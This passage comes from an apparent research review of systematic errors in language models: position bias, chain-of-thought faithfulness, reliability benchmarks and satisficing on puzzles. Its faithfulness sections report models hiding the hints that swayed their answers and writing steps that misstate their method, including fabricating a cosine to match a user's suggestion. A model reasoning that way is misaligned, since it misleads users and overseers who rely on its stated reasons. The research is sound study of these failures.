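| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. The first token gains influence because it contributes both directly and through the second token, which has already absorbed some of its information.

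They also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The right item was equally likely to be in any position, but the networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. This is good evidence that the networks' design, rather than the data, caused the preference.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that attention in large models does not collapse onto the first token the way the proof describes. It adds that a realistic theory has to include the connections that carry each token's own information from layer to layer. Many models also represent distance in a way that favours nearby text, which partly offsets the pull towards the beginning.

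Models often find information at the beginning or end of a long text more easily than information in the middle. Researchers disagree about why. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the models' design makes this pattern inevitable and that it is present before training starts. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces it to the tasks models are trained on. Tasks that required information from far back produced a preference for the beginning, tasks that required recent information produced a preference for the end, and training on both produced the full pattern.

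These explanations can be combined, since the design may create an initial bias that training strengthens or reduces. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, networks with a mechanism for representing position neglected the middle after training on data in which the right item was always first or last, but not when the data had no preferred position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect also varies with the model, the task and the length of the text, which would be surprising if the design alone determined it.

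### Which environment the shortcut suits

Ecological rationality judges a method by how well it fits its environment. A language model has at least two environments, the text it learns from and the requests it later answers, and these may be quite different. Bhatia's model has an almost perfect method for random boards, but someone stuck on the last few moves of a puzzle needs help with boards that the model's training left out.

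The preference for likely answers is easier to defend. In ordinary writing, "their owl" is usually a typing error for "their own", so a system that reads it that way will usually be right. McCoy and colleagues accept that this habit is useful for correcting mistakes. It is harmful when someone wants an exact copy of an unusual sentence, or needs to decode a message that really is about an owl. Defending the habit therefore requires showing that it works for the requests people actually make. Success on training text is only indirect evidence of that.

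*Lost in the Middle* offers a similar defence of position bias. Like models, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and the paper treats both patterns as adaptations to a mixture of demands on memory. If that is right, the bias suited the tasks that produced it. But it can still cause errors in other tasks, such as answering a lawyer's questions about a contract, where the clauses in the middle matter as much as those on the first page.

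The reversal curse is harder to defend, because it does not suit the text that models learn from. Berglund and colleagues point out that writers often state the same fact in both orders. After reading that Daphne Barrington directed a film, a learner well adapted to such text would consider her name more likely to follow the film's title, but GPT-3 gave her name no extra probability.

Golovneva and colleagues found that models trained to read text both forwards and backwards did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards, even with the same total amount of computation. Reading every text in both directions doubles the number of tokens, so the models trained this way read less new text. Training only forwards could still be a reasonable use of limited computation, despite the occasional failure. That depends on how much reading less new text hurt the other models' performance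 on other tasks.

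## Studies of the reasoning that models write down

Bounded rationality is a standard for procedures as well as answers, so we need to know what procedure produced an error to decide whether it came from a sensible shortcut. A model's chain of thought may not describe its procedure accurately, even though it looks like a direct record. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the reasoning that produced the answer.

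A chain of thought can be unfaithful because its steps had no effect on the answer, or because it leaves out something that did. Researchers test whether the steps matter by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes. To test for omissions, they add a hint to the question and check whether the hint appears in the chain of thought.

### Changing a step

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models the beginning of a solution to a math word problem and asked them to finish it. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, Shane gives him three times that many, and Sam then takes half of Mark's total, which leaves Mark with 28. When the beginning wrongly stated that 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27.

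The experiment covered 13 models and five kinds of change, with 100 problems from GSM8K for each kind. These are the average losses in accuracy compared with an unaltered beginning:

| Change | Example | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | "9 × 4 = 15" | 18.0 |
| Different units | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 8.6 |
| False claim by an authority | The problem's author thinks that 40 + 5 = 4 | 2.8 |
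| Missing steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is" | 2.2 |
| Unnecessary steps | A remark about Rachel's favourite number | 0.4 |

Wrong calculations reduced accuracy most in small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. Accuracy did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. When given a solution that stated 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini's response described this as a typo and used 33. Larger models had less of an advantage when units were changed, which lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 8 points.

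Some of these losses are hard to interpret. The unit conversions were correct, and Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions didn't say which unit to use, so an answer marked wrong might have been right. The false claims were often absurd and came just after the correct equation, so the small loss doesn't show that plausible false claims would also do little harm. In the published example of unnecessary steps, the added text reveals the answer to the problem, Rachel's age.

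A model that repeats an error planted in its written reasoning has used the faulty step without checking it. If the model still gets the right answer, it may have noticed the error, or it may have ignored the written steps altogether.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's own correct solution, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They then classified what the model wrote. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, and it usually carried on correctly without mentioning the error. The figure rose to 22.3% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

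The written steps therefore seem to matter more when the model finds the problem hard. The kind of error doesn't explain the difference, because wrong numbers misled Gemma 64.5% of the time on the hard test's multistep arithmetic. Some wrong answers on hard problems could be new mistakes unrelated to the planted error, but wrong continuations reused more of the planted wording than correct ones did, which suggests that the planted error often caused them. However, when human readers checked one sample of hard-test answers classified as following the error, they reclassified 40% as ignoring it, so the 40.9% figure may be too high.

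Gemma's result on GSM8K is surprising because Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, which are about the same size, lost 35 and 29 points from wrong calculations on the same test in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment. The reason may be that Aravindan and Kejriwal presented the partial solution as part of the task, and a model that has to complete a given solution may treat it as correct so far.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared how often the answers of 16 models depended on individual reasoning steps. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on a school maths test and a test of judging whether film reviews are positive. For the reasoning model o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. However, writing more reasoning does not guarantee that the steps matter. On the film reviews, Grok-4's steps mattered even less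 in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode.

Reasoning training can also make models less likely to follow a planted error, as Jia and Mu found in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The two results are compatible because a model that checks its work can depend on its written steps and still recover when one is wrong.

Instructions also affect what a test with planted errors measures. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted errors in the reasoning of eleven Claude and GPT models. Each model had to give the answer that the altered reasoning led to and, separately, an answer worked out from scratch. Saffarini rated 56.1% of trials faithful, with 67% to 69% for the newest large models and 35% to 42% for the smallest. In *Fragile Thoughts*, where the task was to solve the problem, the stronger models followed errors least. Ability could explain both results, since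 following flawed reasoning on request and correcting it while solving a problem both take skill.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as the opinion of a supposed authority, that pointed towards a particular answer. The hints changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested reasoning models in a similar way with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity.

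Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each kind of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor thought a particular wrong answer was correct. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

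DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study. The increase doesn't mean that the model had become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The model may also have changed.

The method of judging had a large effect within Young's study too. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. These are the rates of acknowledgement under each method:

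| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and Claude's stricter judgment differ most on the expert's opinion. A model that mentions the professor in passing passes the phrase search, even if it then presents its answer as the result of its own analysis. Claude judged models to be least open about hints that appealed to consistency or authority.

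Newer models also acknowledge some influences more often than others. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a person's preferences, for example in politics, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models mentioned tailoring more often when the prompt stated the preference outright than when they had to infer it from material such as emails.

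Models can give misleading reasons even when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a case in which a model answers "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one answer must be wrong, and the written reasons can't fully explain why the model said "yes" both times. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests, though reasoning models were generally more faithful than others.

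### Looking inside the network

In hint experiments, researchers infer a model's reasons from changes in its answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) directly examined the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that are easier to interpret and traced how those parts influenced each other. To check the results, they suppressed the corresponding activity in the original network and observed how its output changed.

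In one example, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't calculate such a cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. (The cosine is about 0.76, with the angle in radians.) The written steps look like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.

Inside the network, Claude had worked backward, dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to it. Suppressing the activity that represented "4" or "divide by 5" made Claude less likely to write 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion, Claude's steps changed to reach the new number. But when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, a calculation it could do, it worked out the square root of 64 and gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

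Claude also misdescribed how it adds. To find 36 + 59, one part of the network produced an estimate near 92, while another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When a user asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which mostly describe how people add. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation, unlike a chain of thought, could not have contributed to the answer. The example shows that a model can lack insight into its own method, but not that the steps it writes before an answer are useless.

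These cases can't show how common such mismatches are. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in those examples, the method captured only a small part of what the network was doing. It also could not explain why Claude used the user's answer.

### Whether an incomplete account is a false one

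*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) concludes that a chain of thought is text produced by computations that happen largely elsewhere, and was never really the model's own reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the more moderate view, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, that a chain of thought is useful for communication but can't be relied on as an explanation without further checks.

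Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments do not distinguish a false account of a model's reasoning from an incomplete one. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint but that did not mention the hint. When they gave the model the original question with this reasoning but without the hint, it became more likely to choose the professor's answer. The unmentioned hint had therefore shaped the written steps, which in turn influenced the answer.

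This is good evidence that the written steps can affect the answer even when they omit the hint. But the hint also affected many answers directly, without going through the steps. For Gemma 3 4B, the direct effect was significantly larger on two of three tests.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and found that, when Gemma 3 4B was given the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that a single chain often leaves out the hint because the chain is a compressed account. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach 89% in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>), and a user normally sees just one. For hints hidden in data or formatting, extra attempts made little difference in the small models. The model used to detect mentions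 of the hint was also unreliable. It missed 69% of them, and only 36% of those it reported were real.

People misreport their reasons too. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. We don't conclude that people never reason, or that the reasons they give never affect what they do.

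A model's method can be sound even if its description of that method is false. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit is a sensible way to add two numbers, even if Claude describes a different method. Working backwards from the user's answer is a poor way to check a calculation, but Claude's written steps look orderly, and someone who read only those steps would have no reason to criticise the method except the inaccurate cosine.

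## Failures collected from use, and tests of reliability

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by suspecting a weakness and building a test for it. Users find others by accident, when a chatbot gives a ridiculous answer to an ordinary question, and some post screenshots. These posts can reveal mistakes no researcher had thought to look for, but they are a badly biased sample because people rarely share correct answers or unremarkable mistakes.

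If people ask a model a million easy questions a day and it gets 99.9% of them right, it still gives a thousand wrong answers a day. Only the funniest few would spread on social media, so a model that made ten times as many mistakes might look no worse there. Shared failures also come mostly from questions with obvious answers, because users who can't judge an answer won't notice that it is wrong.

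A shared failure therefore needs the same repeated testing as any other suspected weakness. Google DeepMind ran such tests on a large scale for Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026.

### Right once and right every time

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy.

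If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, the chance that four answers are all correct (pass^4) is 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89%. The chance that at least one is correct (pass@4) is 1 − 0.03<sup>4</sup>, or almost exactly 100%. So about one time in nine, a user who needs all four answers to be right will get at least one wrong, even though a user who can pick the best of the four will almost always have a correct one.

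That calculation assumes that every prompt is equally hard for the model. These three imaginary models all have an accuracy of 97%, but their errors are spread differently:

| How the model does on the prompts | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every prompt | 97% | 88.5% | almost 100% |
| Always right on 94% of prompts, right half the time on the other 6% | 97% | 94.4% | 99.6% |
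| Always right on 97% of prompts, always wrong on the other 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A pass^4 well above 88.5% means that the errors cluster on particular prompts. Uneven difficulty can only raise pass^4, so a value below 88.5% would be due to chance in a small sample. Comparing pass^4 with pass@4 shows whether the model can never solve the hard prompts or solves them only sometimes. Whether errors cluster matters to users, who can learn to avoid a few bad prompts but not errors that might turn up anywhere.

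### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit after the release of new models. They added questions from public lists of failures and from elementary exams to make a pilot set of 500 prompts, which they used to identify 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill, so that no model could have seen them in training.

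The finished exam covers 20 skills with 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants. Faisal writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

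Under the strict family score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without access to web search or code. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, and all five scored 100% when they needed to solve a family only once in four tries. On the strict family score, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The lowest score among the 18 models was 18.6%.

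The errors are not spread evenly across families. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, so if they were, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only 61% of families (0.97<sup>16</sup>). Astra, with 97.8% on single attempts, would pass about 70%, but it passed 92.4%. The average of 85.8% is not comparable to the 89% in the example above, which was for four correct answers in a row.

The errors of the best models are therefore heavily clustered. Astra's missing 7.6% is equivalent to about ten families. If all its mistakes fell in ten families, it would be wrong about 30% of the time on those and never on the other 126. This clustering fits systematic failure much better than a small, constant risk of a slip on any easy question. The family score cannot distinguish a model that fails one variant every time from one that fails all four occasionally, but pass^4 on the individual prompts can.

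Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual mistakes were common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include a picture, but the figures still imply that a prompt with a picture led to about twice as many wrong answers as a text-only prompt.

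More reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so saving effort explains the text errors better than the visual ones. If a model has misread a picture, its further reasoning may build on that mistake.

Compared with the models, people do less well than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. It is also unclear whether people would be more consistent. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right on every prompt would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time, although people's errors probably cluster too.

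### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could solve it and that a failure would look absurd. These rules deliberately preserve social media's bias towards striking mistakes, which suits an exam meant to expose weaknesses. But the exam leaves out every question that the panel always answered correctly, and there may be far more of those, so Astra's score does not show how often it fails on easy questions in everyday use.

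One wrong answer out of 20 was enough to include a question. If each of the five panel models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, there would be a 46% chance of at least one error in the 20 answers. Some of the seeds may therefore be no harder than the questions the team discarded.

The panel could also have affected the ranking. It included two models from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). If newer models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models had more chances to get into the exam. This may have helped OpenAI take the top two places, though nobody can tell how much without scores on questions chosen another way.

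Google keeps 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. It is also running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, so future versions of the prompt set will probably have the same bias towards prompts that models fail.

### Walking to the car wash

One failure shared in 2026 began as a joke and has since been studied in a controlled experiment. In February, a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*.

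The start-up Opper put the question to 53 models within days. Its founder reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that 11 of them answered correctly on a single run, but only five did so in all ten further runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. A single run could also underrate a model. GLM-4.7 failed its single run but was right in six of the next ten, according to Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*.

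Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said "drive". Opper concluded that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 changed its answer from one run to the next. Each person answered only once, so the human figure could mean that most people always get the question right and a minority always get it wrong.

A model may answer "drive" because of a general bias towards driving rather than an understanding of the problem, so Li and colleagues also used questions where walking is the right answer, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. In one experiment, they measured how strongly seven openly available models favoured walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The distance should make no difference to someone who wants to wash a car.

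Distance had a large effect on all seven models. Their preference for walking to the car wash fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but it started lower. Six of the models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was ten metres away.

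Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday problems in which a small edit reverses the best choice, such as changing a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. They tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. When a hidden condition applied, the models took it into account 80% to 100% of the time. But they also acted as if it applied in 12% to 39% of cases where it didn't, compared with 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 missed almost no conditions that applied but acted on ones that didn't 18% of the time, so a test without the second half of each pair would have ranked it too high.

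Problems like the car wash, where something has to be present at the destination, remained the hardest. The models chose correctly in 73% of these cases and in at least 92% of cases of each other kind. On average, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

The error can disappear when a model has to state the goal first. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Its score on the car wash question rose from 0% to 85% over 20 trials, while details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions worked 100 times out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0% to 30% of the time inside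 a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

Jo's experiment had no version in which walking was correct, so the instructions may simply have favoured driving. That seems unlikely for Sonnet 4.6, since all 100 of its answers mentioned that the car had to be there. But Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two halves of a pair apart, by about four percentage points. Instructions that help models answer the famous question may do little to help them with hidden conditions in general.

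Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a larger test called SaliTrap, with 1,145 requests that can't work as stated. They include carrying water in a slotted spoon and paying with a photograph of banknotes, and they come with numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the request. Four models took both this test and the one with 100 pairs, with very different results:

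| Model | Right choice when a hidden condition applied (100 pairs) | Avoided the trap (SaliTrap) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 41.2% |

The format explains some of the gap, because choosing between two options is easier than objecting to a request unprompted. The selection of questions probably explains much of the rest. Li and colleagues chose their problems by human ratings alone, before any model had answered them. Wu and colleagues rewrote theirs until a strong model failed, and they state that their results do not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. DeepSeek V4 Pro does well in one column and badly in the other, so quoting either result alone would be misleading.

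Walking to nearby places is a sensible default that goes wrong only on unusual errands. One could defend it as a rational shortcut because checking every errand for hidden conditions takes more effort than it is worth. This defence fails when a model has already made the check, since ignoring a condition after finding it saves hardly any effort. On one of the longer prompts given to Sonnet 4.6, seven of 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the request in 44% of SaliTrap's cases.

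The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam tested those leading models, but only four of its 136 families concern common sense and the physical world. Asking the leading models the original question would no longer reveal much, since they may have learned the answer from the publicity.

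### Details that arrive one at a time

The car wash question is unusual, but users often leave out details that a model needs. Someone might ask for a program that sorts a list of customers, then add that it should sort by date, and later that it should skip closed accounts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models and compared the results with prompts that gave all the information at once. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower in the conversations.

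Most of the loss was in reliability, with a smaller loss in the models' best performance. When a model made a mistake early in a conversation, it tended not to recover. Some models similarly carried errors planted in written reasoning through to a wrong answer, though in these conversations the model made the first mistake itself.

Later work suggests that the models already had the necessary ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. A method aimed at this mismatch greatly reduced the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained a copy of a model that saw a task spread over several messages to respond like another copy that saw the whole task in a single prompt. After this training, models with 3 billion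 to 14 billion weights reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance.

No stronger model supplied the answers, so the training must have drawn on skills the models already had. Because the training changed their weights, though, the original models might not have done as well with better instructions alone. The experiments used small models, although Chen and colleagues report that the leading models of the time had the same problem.

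Guessing at missing details can save the user time answering questions when the guess is right. But this habit is harder to defend as a good fit for the model's environment than a preference for walking short distances. Incomplete requests are common in records of real conversations, so a model that can't recover from a wrong guess will fail during ordinary use.

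## Whether models spend limited thinking well

A chain of thought doesn't reliably show how a model reached a wrong answer. A study from November 2026 instead reconstructed possible rules from the wrong answers.

### The rule behind a wrong answer

ARC is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids contain several shapes, and the rule is to colour the odd one out red and the rest blue.

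In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rules that people and models had followed when they got these puzzles wrong. For each puzzle they had a correct program, written in a small language of 160 operations such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. They gave Google's Gemini this program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. After Gemini's 15 tries per answer, they ran all the edited programs, kept those that reproduced the answer (allowing a mismatch of one or two cells in larger grids) and deleted any lines that no longer affected the result.

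For the odd-one-out puzzle, a program that colours the *rightmost* shape red reproduces the most common wrong answer. This rule fits the first two example pairs but not the third.

The human answers came from more than 1,700 people. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle and answers only one or two cells away from correct, which were probably slips. The method reproduced 49.1% of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts. It did slightly better with models, reproducing between 51.5% and 62.8% of the wrong answers from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. These figures count an error each time it occurs. If each distinct wrong grid counts only once, the figures are 44.4% for people and between 43% and 54% for models.

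A program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule that the person or model used. Half of the human errors that the method reproduced fit at least two different programs. The method also can't add lines to a program, so it probably misses errors that come from making a rule too complicated.

### Simpler rules and wrong features

The programs that fitted wrong answers were shorter than the correct programs. In one puzzle, the solver has to try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that matches some scattered coloured cells. Some people's answers fitted a program that always used the same reflection, which made fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary.

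Because the edits can shorten a program but not lengthen it, LeGris and colleagues needed a comparison. They had Gemini edit the same programs to reproduce *correct* answers, and these controls were 5.2% shorter than the originals. Programs for people's errors on the same set of puzzles were 19.1% shorter, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. The table gives this extra shortening for the models, along with the share of reproduced errors whose rule fits some but not all of the example pairs:

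| Model and effort | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening, 56 shared puzzles | Extra shortening, all puzzles | Rule fits some examples, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3 points | 24.5 points | 14.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3 points | 21.1 points | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6 points | 15.3 points | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 points | 14.7 points | 33.6% |

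The shared puzzles are those on which people and every model setting made at least one error. Using only these makes the comparison fairer, because a weak model fails many easy puzzles that a strong one solves.

The most common error was applying the right operation to the wrong feature, such as choosing the red shape by its position instead of its oddness. This accounted for 45.2% of the reproduced human errors and 42.6% to 63.7% of the models' errors, with higher shares in the more accurate models. Gemini classified the errors, and when the team tested the whole procedure on 148 planted errors of known kinds, it identified the right kind about three-quarters of the time.

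### Is this satisficing?

LeGris and colleagues think these patterns are consistent with satisficing, Simon's term for stopping at the first option that is good enough. For example, someone who checked only the first two pairs would accept the rightmost-shape rule. The results for GPT-OSS-120B also fit, since with more effort it made fewer errors, and its remaining errors involved less simplification.

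Most of the errors look different from that example. Of the human errors that the method reproduced, 77.4% came from programs that fit none of the example pairs, 20.9% from programs that fit some, and 1.7% from programs that fit all of them. Since the method reproduced only 49.1% of the errors, rules that fit at least one example explain about 11% of all the wrong attempts (22.6% of 49.1%). A rule that fails every example is not good enough by any obvious standard, though a solver who checked it carelessly might have accepted it. The same problem arises for the models. At low effort, GPT-OSS-120B mostly produced rules that fit no examples, and rules that fit some of them became more common as its effort increased.

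The evidence of simplification also needs a better comparison. Leaving steps out of a program that produces the correct grid will usually make it produce a wrong one, so wrong answers might have shorter programs even if the models weren't saving effort. Comparing them with wrong answers made by random edits would show how much of the shortening this explains. It would be harder to explain in this way why the shortening steadily declined as one model's effort increased.

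Across people and the four model settings, higher accuracy went with less shortening (correlation −0.80), but this is based on only five data points, three of them from the same model. The correlation is −0.97 for the four model settings alone, so people fit the trend less well. Across all the puzzles, people's errors involved slightly less shortening than those of GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, although people solved only 59.9% of puzzles on a single attempt and the model solved 72.3%. Accuracy depends on ability as well as effort, so the best evidence about effort is the comparison within GPT-OSS-120B.

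If people check a rule against the examples in order and stop early, their rules should fit the first examples more often than the last. Among the rules that fit only some examples, they did, by 35.8% to 16.4%. On the shared puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B's rules clearly favored the first examples only at high effort. Across all puzzles, its rules favored them at every effort level, but Qwen's did not. LeGris and colleagues point out that the puzzle designers may have tended to put simpler examples first, which would produce the same pattern. Shuffling the examples would test this.

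People and models also failed on different puzzles. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. This makes it less likely that people and models search for rules in the same way, but both could still be satisficing, since two solvers can each settle for an easy rule and differ about which rules are easy. LeGris and colleagues say that a formal case for resource rationality would require modelling what people and models are trading off, and their study doesn't measure these trade-offs.

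### Choosing between two methods

A more direct test is whether models change their method when a different one takes less work. Suppose two of four switches, A to D, control a lamp that lights only when both are on, so there are six possible pairs. One way to find the right pair is to check each pair in turn against a record of past trials. Another is to go through the record and cross off the pairs that each trial rules out, which requires keeping track of all the pairs that remain.

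Crossing off pairs works well when the lamp lights only if both of its switches are on. If it lights with only A and B on, that trial leaves just one pair. Crossing off works less well when the lamp lights only if exactly one of its two switches is on, because the same trial then leaves four pairs, each combining A or B with C or D.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave four models 3,000 abstract puzzles like these, with between 3 and 16 candidates, which made between 3 and 120 pairs. The models mostly tested one pair at a time when there were very few candidates, and moved towards crossing off as the number grew. On "exactly one" puzzles, the two DeepSeek models made this change less often, and the two Qwen models hardly made it at all. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate on every kind of puzzle, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a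 reasoning model, got worse on the "exactly one" kind as candidates were added.

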